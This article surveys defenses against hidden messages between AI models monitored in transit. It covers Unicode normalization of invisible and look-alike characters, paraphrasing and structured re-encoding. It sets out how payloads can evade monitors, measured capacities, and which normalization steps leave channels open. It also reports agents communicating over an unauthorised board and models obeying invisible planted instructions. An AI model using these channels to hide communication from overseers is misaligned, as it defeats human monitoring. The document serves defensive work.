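# Text canonicalization and paraphrasing as defenses against hidden messages between AI models

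## How text can carry hidden information, and what a rewriter does

Canonicalization and paraphrasing are two ways of rewriting a message in transit to keep hidden information from reaching the receiver. Canonicalization replaces all equivalent forms of a text or data structure with one standard form. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Both interest people who run systems of AI models, because those models exchange a lot of text.

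Suppose two instances (running copies) of a language model communicate over a monitored connection. The first reads a customer's file and sends a summary, which the second turns into a letter. A monitor, human or automated, reads everything that they send each other. Many versions of the summary would satisfy the monitor equally well. One might use a different synonym in the third line, and another might give the same two findings in the opposite order. If the two instances treat such differences as a code, the summary also carries a hidden message.

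A covert channel passes information in a way that a system's designers did not intend and its monitors do not see. Steganography means hiding a message inside text or data that looks ordinary. The hidden information is called the payload, and its size is measured in bits. A rewriter is any program or model that transforms a message in transit to remove any payload.

Operators have some reason to expect agents to communicate in ways nobody planned. Shivam (2026) described how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to operate independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. An operator who finds such a channel can close it, but a payload hidden inside an approved message is harder to block because the operator needs the message to get through.

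### Confinement and the prisoners' problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can let someone else's program work on confidential data without the program passing that data to its owner. Blocking files and direct messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that suitable limits on the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. To eliminate it, he proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the channel. The customer would work out the bill from published specifications, and the owner would accept or reject it, as with a purchase order. If full enforcement costs too much, the customer can tolerate some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

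The purchase-order solution does not carry over to a summary that a language model writes. A customer who could work out the summary in advance would have no need of the model. That leaves limits on form, and a rewriter imposes such limits after the fact. (Lampson himself kept the word "covert" for channels that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the load of the machine, and he called the bill a legitimate channel. The broader sense given above covers a payload in the bill too.)

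Ten years later, in 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented the prisoners' problem, which he published in 1984. Two accomplices are in widely separated cells and can write to each other only through the warden's messengers. The warden allows the letters on condition that he can read everything in them, so the prisoners have to hide their escape plan in letters that look harmless. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) explain in *On The Limits of Steganography* that the story was a ruse to get academics interested in a classified problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles without revealing their location.

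Simmons's prisoners hid their messages in authentication data, not in their wording. They had insisted on attaching this data because they expected forged letters. Simmons later explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a message with *m* open bits and *r* bits of authentication can carry *l* hidden bits, where *l* is less than *r*. Only *r* − *l* bits then authenticate anything, and the open message does not change. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the prisoners' scenario to introduce hiding messages in natural language.

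A passive warden reads the letters and raises an alarm if something looks wrong, while an active warden alters them. Simmons's warden could already alter letters, though he hoped to use that power for forgery. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives a better model for a rewriter: the American postal censors of the Second World War, who deleted lovers' X's, moved the hands of watches in the mail and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had preserved the news of a death but removed a word that evidently mattered, without knowing what it stood for.

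Anderson also worked out when an active warden can block a channel completely. The warden needs a model of the communication at least as good as the prisoners' own, and the hidden information must be cleanly separable from the open information. He can then replace the hidden part with noise. If the two can't be separated cleanly, he can only reduce the rate at which hidden information gets through. In a picture, for example, he can add as much noise as the sender can without spoiling it, but he doesn't know which parts matter because the prisoners share a secret key. Lampson had made a similar point about programs that signal through their effect on a computer's speed. With a suitable encoding, the data gets through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

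### Entropy and capacity

Information is measured in bits. Suppose a model begins each reply with one of eight openings, all equally good and equally common. A receiver who knows the list learns three bits from seeing which opening the model used, because three yes-or-no answers pick out one item from eight (2³ = 8). Entropy generalizes this count to texts that may not be equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to specify which of several possible texts the sender wrote. If the openings have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of *p* · log₂(1/*p*) over all of them. For eight equally likely openings, this is 3 bits. If one opening appears in half of all replies and the other seven share the rest evenly, the entropy falls to about 2.4 bits, and if the model always uses the same opening, it is 0.

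In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to encode information in its opening sentence. The model began its answer with one of 18 set sentences, each standing for an election year that it had to infer from a user's biography. This choice can carry up to log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. The model then guessed the user's politics more accurately than a model that answered directly. A control model that picked its opening at random gained nothing, so the benefit came from the choice of sentence, not the extra words.

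The content a text has to convey uses up some of its entropy, and only the rest is available for hiding. Anderson put the upper limit on hidden information at the entropy of the permitted encodings minus the entropy of the permitted cover messages, which is the freedom left once the content is fixed. A news agency, for example, has to report events more or less as they happened, but it can hide information in how it reports them.

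Capacity is the number of hidden bits that a receiver can reliably recover, per character, per kilobyte or per message. Entropy sets an upper limit on it, and a rewriter tries to push it lower. In Roger and Greenblatt's notation the quantity is H(M) − H(M | M̂), where M is the payload that the sender put in and M̂ is what the receiver reads out. It is the receiver's uncertainty before decoding minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. To estimate it, they count the fraction *f* of messages from which the receiver recovers an *n*-bit payload without error, and compute

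C = *n* − *f* · log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) · log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

With the eight openings, *n* is 3. If the rewriter leaves every opening alone, *f* is 1 and the capacity is 3 bits. If it replaces each opening with one chosen at random, the receiver has a one-in-eight chance of reading the right one, and the capacity is 0. If the receiver reads the right opening half the time, the capacity is only about 0.6 bits, not 1.5, because the receiver cannot tell which readings are right. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that the formula underestimates capacity, since it treats any imperfect recovery as a total loss when part of the payload may have survived.

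How much comfort a small capacity offers depends on what the bits are about. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, returned to Lampson's customer and replaced the fixed program with an agent that can reason about what to leak. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer the damaging part of a record to any other part. A strategic agent can spend the whole channel on the one fact that does the most harm, for instance whether a person has a particular diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage supports a limit on harm only under at least one of three conditions:

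- the sender is not strategic;
- the two parties lack the common ground to settle on a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

The last condition can be hard to meet. A diagnosis shared by one person in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, far below the 0.6 bits that survived in the example of the openings. That example concerned a single message, and the total across many messages in a large system is a separate question. Schroeder de Witt supports his case by argument rather than measurement. He assumes that separate agents will arrive at the same fact and the same code, and his evidence for this comes mostly from coordination games, in which language models do tend to converge on the obvious choice.

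### Three levels, three kinds of rewriting

A payload can sit in three places in a text. An ordinary status report serves to show them:

> The backup finished at 02:00 and found no errors.

At the character level, a hidden message can be in the code points, the numbers by which a computer stores letters, spaces and punctuation. Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same changes the code point but not how the sentence looks on screen. At the wording level, the message can be in the choice between sentences that report the same facts, such as "The backup finished at 02:00 with no errors" and "The backup ended at 2 a.m. with no errors". At the meaning level, it can be in the choice of which facts to mention. "The backup finished at 02:00 and took forty minutes" may be just as true and just as welcome to the reader, but it gives the backup's duration instead of saying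 that there were no errors.

The three kinds of rewriting differ in what they can change. Character normalization works on the character level, giving equivalent characters one standard code and leaving the words alone. The Unicode standard, which assigns the codes, defines normalized forms, but they do not cover every look-alike. Re-encoding in a standard format applies to structured messages, which have named fields and values. A program reads the fields and writes them out again under fixed rules for order, spacing and number format. This also works on the character level, so a sentence inside a text field stays the same word for word. Paraphrasing changes the wording. It usually removes information hidden at the character level too, because the paraphraser writes fresh text, except where it copies a name, a quotation or a line of code. None of the three removes a payload carried by the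 meaning if the rewriter preserves that meaning.

Anderson's idea of equivalence classes connects these ideas. A class contains all the texts that mean the same thing. A compression program would need to keep only one text from each class, and the information it discarded could have carried a payload. Canonicalization deliberately discards that information by replacing every text in a class with the same fixed member, so the receiver learns nothing from which one the sender chose. This is feasible for characters and data formats, where a standard can list the equivalents, but nobody has such a list for English sentences. A paraphraser therefore picks some other member of the class, and it removes more hidden information the less its choice depends on the original wording. If half the sender's words survive the paraphrase, they may still carry part of the payload.

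People can also hide messages by choosing among equivalent wordings. *Linguistic Steganography Using Automatically Generated Paraphrases* (Chang and Clark, 2010) proposed embedding bits this way. A program replaces some phrases in a newspaper text with equivalents from a large, automatically generated dictionary and leaves others unchanged, and the pattern of replacements encodes the message. A paraphraser randomizes the same choices that the hider uses. Both have more choices in a loosely worded essay than in a terse error message.

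Such methods could hide little information. Chang and Clark's method would carry one bit per sentence if every sentence contained a usable phrase. Earlier systems had reached 0.67 bits per sentence with synonyms and 0.5 with changes of syntax. Bad paraphrases could reveal that a message was hidden, so Chang and Clark checked each candidate against a huge collection of phrases from the web. The loosest check accepted 98% of the grammatical paraphrases, but well over a third of everything it accepted was ungrammatical. The strictest accepted no ungrammatical paraphrases but rejected about 96% of the grammatical ones, which removed most of the capacity.

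More important for a defender, Chang and Clark found that pairs of judges often disagreed about whether a paraphrase kept the meaning of the original. The judges agreed in only 34 of 50 cases, so Chang and Clark dropped the measure as unreliable. Most of the disagreements were about paraphrases that were ungrammatical anyway, so the figure is limited evidence. Still, a rewriter told to change the wording but keep the meaning must distinguish the two, and competent readers do not always agree on how.

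Language models have since loosened the limit on how much a text can hide. Yan and colleagues describe a shift from editing an existing text to generating a new one around the hidden message, so capacity no longer depends on how many edits a text can absorb. A monitor then has no original to compare the text with, and any word may be part of the code. A rewriter that changes only a few suspicious phrases is therefore unlikely to be enough.

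### Removal and detection

Removing a payload is a separate task from detecting one, and a method can succeed at either without the other. Anderson and Petitcolas illustrated the difference with copyright marks, which publishers hide in films and recordings. The warden in the prisoners' problem succeeds by noticing that a letter contains something hidden, whereas a pirate may already know that a recording contains a mark and succeeds by making the mark useless. A rewriter also works by making hidden information useless, but does so as a defence.

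Unlike removal, the classical method of detection requires a reference collection of innocent texts to compare with the suspect one. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for the reasoning traces of language models (the working text that a model writes before its answer), because assembling the collection requires already knowing which traces hide something. Odd wording is also a poor guide, because strange text can be a harmless by-product of training and a good hiding scheme produces text that looks normal. Detection tools have also fallen behind. Yan and colleagues counted 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and found that most of the newer hiding methods can be adapted to large language models, while most of the detectors have not been.

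Anwar and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour instead. They give the same text to its intended receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code, then measure how much the text helps each with a stated task. The difference between the two improvements is the steganographic gap. If the text raises the receiver's score on a set of programming tests by 20 points and the trusted model's by 5, the gap is 15 points. This can expose a payload that no inspection of the text would reveal, but only if the payload helps with the chosen task.

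A rewriter treats every message as suspect and needs neither a reference collection nor a task. The theory is fairly favorable to this defense. Schroeder de Witt, though otherwise pessimistic about confinement, notes that none of the secure steganographic schemes he surveys has principled guarantees against a monitor that deliberately alters messages. However, some withstand simple noise, and a sender who learns that a message arrived damaged can resend it.

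Rewriting delays every innocent message and makes it less precise, and the operator learns very little in return. Lampson observed that a customer whose data leaks will generally have no sign of it, and a successful rewrite likewise gives the operator no sign of whether there was a leak to stop. An operator who wants evidence has to keep the original messages, or watch what happens to the receiver's work when only the rewritten ones arrive. Roger and Greenblatt used the second approach to judge the models of 2023. They inferred that those models were probably not hiding reasoning in their choice of words on mathematics and logic problems, because earlier experiments had found that rewording a model's reasoning did not hurt its answers on such problems.

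## Unicode normalization against invisible and look-alike characters

Hidden messages encoded at the character level are the easiest for a rewriter to remove, because a published standard lists most of the characters that can be substituted for one another. How well this works depends on how the rewriter uses that list, since the best-known normalization steps leave most of an English message's capacity for hidden data intact.

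### Code points and equivalence

People write Unicode code points in base 16 after "U+", so the Latin letter "a" is U+0061. The draft of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) adds 13,047 characters to the standard, for a total of 172,848.

Some characters can be encoded in more than one way. "Ç" can be a single code point, or a plain "C" followed by a separate cedilla that attaches to it. "Ω" has one code as the ohm sign and another as the Greek capital omega. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines such alternatives as canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that have the same underlying identity but may look different, such as the ordinary "A" and the full-width "Ａ" that appears in Chinese and Japanese text, or the digit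 2 and the superscript ².

A program produces the normalized form called NFC by breaking each character into its canonical parts, putting the accents in a fixed order, and rejoining the parts wherever a single code point exists for them. "Ç" then has the same code however the sender typed it, so that choice carries no information. NFKC does the same but also breaks up compatibility variants in the first step, so the full-width "Ａ" becomes an ordinary "A".

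Neither form changes text that consists only of ASCII, the 128 characters of basic English typing, so many English messages pass through unaltered. Joining two normalized strings can produce text that is not normalized, for example if the second begins with an accent stored as a separate character, so a rewriter should process the assembled message rather than its parts.

### Invisible characters and look-alikes

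Unicode normalization makes equivalent texts match, but several kinds of character that can hide messages have no equivalent, so normalization leaves them in place. Zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen, are one such kind. The zero-width space, for example, marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words.

Tag characters are invisible counterparts of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. Capital R, for instance, has one. Unicode originally included them to label the language of a passage. That use is obsolete, but a few flag emoji, including Scotland's, still depend on them.

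A variation selector follows another character and picks one of its approved forms, such as the black-and-white or the red version of a heart. If the character has no such forms, the selector usually has no visible effect.

Homoglyphs are visible, but readers mistake them for other characters, as with the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Some whole words also have look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which a writer can spell entirely in Cyrillic letters.

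Odd characters in a text do not prove that anyone is hiding anything. Rumi, an education company, reported in April 2025 that narrow no-break spaces kept turning up in longer answers from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. People took the spaces for a secret watermark, and OpenAI replied that they were a side effect of training.

Unicode has two defenses against homoglyphs, both written mainly to catch spoofed names such as false web addresses. One, mixed-script detection, checks whether all the characters in a string can belong to the same script (Latin, Cyrillic and so on). It catches "paypal" written with two Cyrillic letters but not "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic, because all the letters then come from one script.

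The other defense is the skeleton, a simplified version of a string that software uses for comparison. For left-to-right text the Unicode Consortium computes it in four steps:

1. Break every character into its canonical parts.
2. Delete the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable in display, which include the zero-width ones.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its group of look-alikes, taken from a published list.
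4. Break the result into canonical parts again.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical.

### Capacity in 40 language varieties

Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, measured how much information such characters can hide in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. They studied watermarks, which people add to a text to check its origin later. A watermark's owner wants it to survive, so the steps that the paper treats as attacks are a rewriter's defenses. The researchers used the same 1,012 sentences in every language, translated by people, so differences between languages come from the writing system, not the content.

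They model two ways of hiding bits. In substitution, the sender replaces a character with a look-alike or a compatibility variant. Let *S*(*c*) be the set of forms available for a character *c*, including *c* itself. Choosing among them conveys log₂ |*S*(*c*)| bits, which is 3 bits for a character with seven substitutes and none for a character without any. Weighting each character by its frequency *p*(*c*) in real text gives the average:

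substitution capacity = Σ *p*(*c*) · log₂ |*S*(*c*)| bits per character.

In insertion, the sender leaves each gap between characters empty or puts one of *m* invisible characters into it. With *g* gaps per character,

insertion capacity = *g* · log₂(*m* + 1) bits per character.

For English, *m* is 4 and *g* is about 0.99, so insertion carries 0.99 · log₂ 5, or 2.30 bits per character. Substitution carries 4.78, for a total of 7.09 (the parts are rounded). A 1,000-character message could therefore hide about 7,090 bits. Plain English text usually takes 8 bits per character to store, so that is enough for a second message of almost 900 characters.

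English and Swahili have the highest capacity for hidden data of the 40 languages, and Khmer has the lowest, at 2.14 bits per character. Script accounts for 96% of the variation in capacity. Unicode contains many full-width and mathematical versions of the Latin letters, partly for compatibility with older character sets, but hardly any variants of most Indic letters. Agents that write to each other in English can therefore hide about as much data per character as any writing system allows.

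The English figure counts every possible substitute, including conspicuous ones. When Nemecek and colleagues used substitutes wherever they could, mixed-script detection flagged 94.7% of English words. Many substitutes also look different from the originals. In a typical reader's fonts, only about 16% of the English substitution capacity comes from substitutes that look nearly or exactly identical to the originals, and most of those are alternatives to the ordinary space. This estimate is based on comparing images of the characters, not on tests with human readers. Invisible characters do not have this problem, so against a human monitor the 2.30 bits from insertion are more useful to a sender than the 4.78 bits from substitution.

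The receiver in these tests also had a copy of the original text. A receiver without it could not tell from a look-alike alone which character had been replaced, and would often misjudge what the alternatives were. Therefore, 4.78 bits per character is an upper limit for substitution.

### What each step removes

A rewriter reduces capacity by turning different characters into the same one. To measure this, Nemecek and colleagues replaced the number of available forms in the formula with the number of distinct forms left after rewriting. If a letter has eight forms and a rewriter merges them into four, the letter's capacity falls from 3 bits to 2. Because halving the sender's options removes only one bit per character, partial defenses have little effect.

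The table gives the share of total capacity that survived each step, on average and for English. The last column applies the English shares to a message of 1,000 characters.

| Step | What it mainly removes | Average share left | English share left | Bits left in 1,000 English characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7,090 |
| NFC | Canonical duplicates | 0.99 | 1.00 | 7,090 |
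| Mixed-script detection | Letters from a foreign script | 0.93 | 0.96 | 6,800 |
| NFKC | Compatibility variants | 0.83 | 0.72 | 5,100 |
| Skeleton mapping, keeping invisible characters | Listed look-alikes | 0.68 | 0.64 | 4,500 |
| NFC and removal of zero-width characters | Invisible insertions | 0.51 | 0.67 | 4,800 |
| All of these folds combined | Both kinds of hiding | Detection at chance | Detection at chance | None detected |

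NFC offers almost no protection because senders have little use for canonical duplicates. Mixed-script detection does slightly better. Look-alikes from other scripts could carry 1.99 bits per English character on their own, but excluding them lowers the substitution capacity only from 4.78 to 4.50 bits per character, because the same letters still have full-width and mathematical variants.

Nemecek and colleagues found that NFKC removes 96% of the compatibility homoglyph pairs but leaves 93% of the cross-script pairs, although they say people usually assume it neutralizes homoglyphs. NFKC folds a full-width "Ａ" into the Latin letter because Unicode treats it as a variant of that letter. It doesn't fold a Cyrillic "а" because that is a different letter with the same shape, and merging the two would corrupt Russian text. NFKC also leaves all four of the invisible characters in place.

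An operator might reasonably apply NFKC and also delete zero-width characters. Based on the paper's figures, this would remove all the insertion capacity and 41% of the substitution capacity in English. About 2.8 bits per character would remain, or about 2,800 bits in a 1,000-character message.

The ranking of the single steps changes with the language, so an operator whose agents write in several languages can't choose one step based on an average. Deleting zero-width characters removes 74% of Khmer's hidden-message capacity and 33% of Swahili's, since Khmer has few look-alikes and depends on insertion. NFKC leaves Japanese with 36% of its substitution capacity and Tamil with 91%.

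A hidden mark can still be detected when only a small part of it survives normalization. Nemecek and colleagues built a detector that has the secret key and the original text. To recognize marked text 95% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate, it needed enough characters to carry roughly ten bits. For English, this meant about 2 characters in untouched text, still about 2 after zero-width characters were removed, and between 4 and 5 after NFKC. For Lao, it needed 93 characters after zero-width characters were removed.

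Only the combined fold defeated the detector. It breaks up compatibility variants, replaces look-alikes with their representative characters, converts every kind of space to an ordinary one and deletes invisible characters. With it applied, the detector's best score in any of the 40 languages was 0.589, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This result is partly due to the design. The fold uses the same Unicode tables from which the paper drew its substitutes, so it would be surprising if many of them survived. A look-alike missing from those tables would be left out of both the measured capacity and the fold. The list of look-alikes is compiled by hand and is known to have sparse coverage of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. The result is therefore strong evidence that the combined fold works on characters Unicode has catalogued, but little evidence about how it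 handles others.

### What the totals leave out

The insertion figure assumes four invisible characters and at most one per gap, and both assumptions understate how much a sender could hide. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, found 121 invisible characters usable for marking documents. With that many, one insertion per gap would carry about 6.9 bits per character, three times the English figure above. A sender could also insert several characters in each gap, so insertion has no fixed maximum capacity unless the message's length in code points is limited.

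Nemecek and colleagues also excluded variation selectors and 1,207 code points that look like a sequence of characters rather than any single character. Unicode's list of look-alikes, for example, maps the letter "œ" to "oe".

Deleting every character that Unicode classes as ignorable removes zero-width characters, variation selectors and tag characters. Many programs delete only the category of "format characters", which includes zero-width and tag characters but not variation selectors, because Unicode classes those as combining marks. The combined fold converts each unusual space into a normal one but doesn't merge repeated spaces, so a sender can still encode a message by choosing between one space and two. The cleaning procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, removes this difference by collapsing runs of spaces.

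Normalization can also miss characters when software falls behind the Unicode standard. The Python library that Nemecek and colleagues used for NFKC had Unicode 14.0 data, while their character tables came from 17.0. Of the 8,275 code points in their substitution sets, 158 were newer than the library's data, so the library left them unchanged. This is why NFKC removed only 96% of the compatibility pairs. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that characters present in two versions normalize the same way in both, but a program cannot fold a character missing from its data. Because version 18.0 adds thousands of characters, the safest policy for a rewriter is to reject or flag any code point that its library lists as unassigned.

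Operators also cannot rely on ordinary text processing to remove invisible characters. Li and colleagues found that their invisible marks survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, including those behind C4, the Pile and FineWeb. Ten tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units a model reads, reliably recognized the marks. The marks also survived being posted to and copied from four websites, including Wikipedia and GitHub. In the table above, the removal of zero-width characters represents copying and pasting with a tool that strips them, but Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that some tools keep them.

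### What normalization damages

The steps that remove the most hidden information also do the most harm to ordinary text. NFKC turns x² into x2 and 10⁵ into 105. It splits ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4, so "1¼ hours" becomes "11/4 hours". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting everything to lower case, which helps with matching but can remove distinctions that matter. Agents that exchange measurements or formulas would need to write powers and fractions in plain characters, such as x^2, before the text reaches the rewriter.

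Deleting invisible characters does very little damage to English text but a great deal to text in some other languages. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighboring letters connect. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of a sequence of Persian letters that means "names" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one. A common Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the first syllable of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala has an unacceptable shape without its joiner. Joiners also hold together multi-part emoji, such as families.

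Invisible characters are common in ordinary text. In the study by Nemecek and colleagues, the 1,012 Persian sentences contained 1,739 zero-width non-joiners, and 22 of the 40 languages already used at least one of the invisible characters that the watermark inserts. A detector that flagged every zero-width character would be useless in those languages.

A rewriter can keep joiners where the script needs them and delete them everywhere else. The Unicode Consortium sets out such rules for names and identifiers. One rule allows a non-joiner only between two letters that would otherwise connect. The rules still leave some room for hidden messages, because a permitted joiner may make no visible difference. In Tamil, most of the allowed sequences look the same with or without the joiner.

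Whether the loss matters depends on who reads the message. *PrahokBART* (2025), a language model for Khmer, was trained on text without invisible characters, on the view that models generally need them only where the appearance of the text depends on them. If only another model reads the message, a Khmer line that breaks in the wrong place does no harm, but a Persian word whose meaning has changed still does.

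Replacing text with its skeleton does the most damage. The skeleton of the digit 1 is a small "l", so "11 errors" becomes "ll errors". The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are not intended for display and compares them to a hash code, an intermediate value that software uses only to check whether two things match. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, so programs using different versions may compute different skeletons for the same text. The developer paultendo similarly writes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the list of look-alikes is for detecting them, not for rewriting text. The list and NFKC also map 31 characters to different replacements, so a rewriter that uses both can produce different results depending on which it applies first.

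The combined fold was the only defense that removed everything in the tests, but it includes skeleton mapping, which makes it unsuitable for delivering messages as it stands. A system can get most of the benefit with a smaller table that maps foreign look-alikes to the expected script and leaves digits and ordinary letters unchanged. *DeBERTa-ConPara* does this with a selected list of Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylized Latin characters. But it also strips accents, which would turn "résumé" into "resume" and would be a poor choice for messages that contain names.

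Another solution is to keep two versions of the text. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning the text of scanned books, releases a lightly normalized version, with NFC applied and zero-width spaces removed. It also makes a heavily normalized version, with NFKC applied, plain quotation marks and no line breaks, but only to check whether two passages are the same. A rewriter could similarly inspect the heavy version and deliver the light one. The light version can still contain look-alikes, so this protects the receiver only if the operator holds back messages that the inspection flags.

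Where agents write only in English, an operator can avoid most of these trade-offs by restricting text to ASCII and a short list of other approved characters. This removes invisible characters as well as foreign and stylized look-alikes. It also rules out some accented names and symbols, but the operator can tell the agents in advance what to write instead.

### How well models read invisible characters

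These capacities describe what a receiver could recover in principle. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five language models recover hidden text in practice. Each model answered simple trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Graves varied how much explanation of the code the model received, from none to complete, and whether it could run Python programs. The 8,308 graded answers include some to control questions with nothing hidden in them.

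The table shows how often each model followed the hidden instruction, averaged over all levels of explanation.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Models with neither tools nor an explanation followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With tools but no explanation, the rate was between 0 and 11%. With both, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Being able to run a program matters because it reduces decoding to simple text handling, which these models do well.

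The high rates are more relevant to hidden messages between AI models. Graves studied outsiders who plant instructions in web pages and documents and usually have no way to explain the code. Two cooperating instances may already share a code, and agents often have tools. However, the tests supplied the code in the prompt, so they do not show that models would agree on one by themselves.

The rates also don't show how often the models decoded the hidden instruction, because a model that decoded it and ignored it counts as a failure to comply. Some results suggest that this happened. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often when the hidden text told them to ignore their previous instructions, though Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often. All five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the low rates don't justify skipping normalization.

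Graves used two kinds of invisible character. The OpenAI models responded to the first kind but barely to the second, while Claude Opus 4 did better with the second. A filter tested against one company's models may therefore fail to remove the characters that another company's models read best.

### Comparing raw and normalized text

Unlike most rewriting, character normalization shows the operator whether there was anything to remove. It always produces the same result from the same text and leaves the words alone, so comparing the message before and after shows what it removed. A paraphraser also regenerates every character, but it changes the wording too, so the same comparison shows differences throughout the text.

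*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) studies security weaknesses in systems that pass text through several AI components. It recommends that, before tokenization, these systems routinely compare the raw text with its canonical form and log the code points that normalization dropped. Schwarz offers this as good practice and does not test it as a defense.

The status report "The backup finished at 02:00 and found no errors." has 49 ASCII characters, so normalization leaves a clean copy unchanged. If a message that reads the same has 60 code points before normalization and 49 after, the log lists the eleven deleted characters and their positions. Replacing a look-alike doesn't change the length, but the log lists the replacement. The operator can therefore see that the message contained unnecessary characters without decoding them.

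The log needs a baseline, since the odd spaces from o3 and o4-mini would have filled it with harmless entries. A character that appears at a steady rate in all of a model's output looks like a quirk of that model. Characters deserve a closer look if they appear only in messages between two agents, or if their pattern varies between messages while the visible text stays much the same. An operator can't tell these cases apart if the rewriter deletes the characters without recording them.

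Normalization has to come before tokenization because the model receives only tokens. Once a tokenizer has turned an invisible character into a token, it is too late to filter the text. *TokSuite* (2025) documents that some tokenizers apply no normalization, while others apply NFC, NFKC or NFD, which splits characters into their parts without joining them again. A tokenizer without normalization may produce different tokens for "é" depending on how the sender typed it.

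If an automated monitor's tokenizer applies NFKC and the receiver's applies no normalization, the monitor reads an ordinary "A" where the receiver reads a full-width one, so the payload never reaches the monitor. Schwarz therefore recommends keeping the tokenizers in a system aligned. Normalizing the text once, in the channel, and giving the result to both monitor and receiver has much the same effect. The log should still record the raw code points.

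The order of the steps also matters. *PrahokBART* removes invisible characters before it applies its other rules, because an invisible character in the middle of a sequence can stop a rule from matching it. For example, a zero-width space between an "e" and its accent prevents NFC from joining them. If the rewriter deletes the space only after applying NFC, the output is not in NFC. Running the whole procedure twice is an easy test, since a sound procedure changes nothing on the second pass.

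Operators who train their own monitor should be careful about the stage at which they normalize text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalizing text helped when the detector was in use but hurt when the training text had been normalized too, because the detector then never saw examples of tampering. Its final version trains on raw text and normalizes only in use. Normalization adds almost no computing time, so it is practical to run on every message. It does not reorder anything, though, so a sender can still hide information in a structured message through the order of the fields and the way the numbers are written, until a program re-encodes the data in a standard format.

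## Re-encoding structured messages in one standard form

Rewriting works best when a specification defines what a message means, because the rewriter can look up which details matter and overwrite the others without having to judge the wording. Network engineers were doing this to internet traffic in the early 2000s, and the same approach suits the structured data that AI agents exchange.

### Active wardens in networks

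Data crosses the internet in packets, each of which starts with a header containing fields such as the sender's address and the packet's length. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built an active warden that rewrites this traffic at a network's firewall. They call packet headers structured carriers because a specification defines what the fields mean. A photograph is an unstructured carrier because no specification defines which differences in color matter.

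Their term "minimal requisite fidelity" means a level of accuracy that users still accept but that destroys hidden messages. For a photograph, human perception sets this level, and the warden can add noise up to that point. Noise would ruin a packet header, because one wrong digit in an address sends the packet to the wrong place. The warden therefore uses the protocol's specification to preserve what is required and overwrite the rest, for example by setting padding bits to zero.

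Fisk and colleagues conclude that a warden can completely eliminate "certain" covert channels in structured carriers. Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier promised, on a 2001 project page, to eliminate "any" such channel. The narrower claim is correct, because some fields have a real function and still leave the sender a choice.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, show that the side effects of normalization depend heavily on which field is changed. They designed a normalizer to stop attackers from sending packets that a security monitor and the receiving computer would interpret differently. To find such ambiguities, they went through the headers of four internet protocols field by field, and they identified more than 70 normalizations. Some have no side effects. For example, the normalizer can clear a header bit that must always be zero, and it can clear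 the padding after the header's options because receivers ignore it.

Normalizing other fields can disrupt their function. The "time to live" field limits how many routers a packet may pass through. Raising low values to a safe minimum breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that sends packets with low limits to map their route. The identification field distinguishes one packet from another, but almost any number will do, so the normalizer can encrypt the sender's number to hide it while keeping packets distinguishable.

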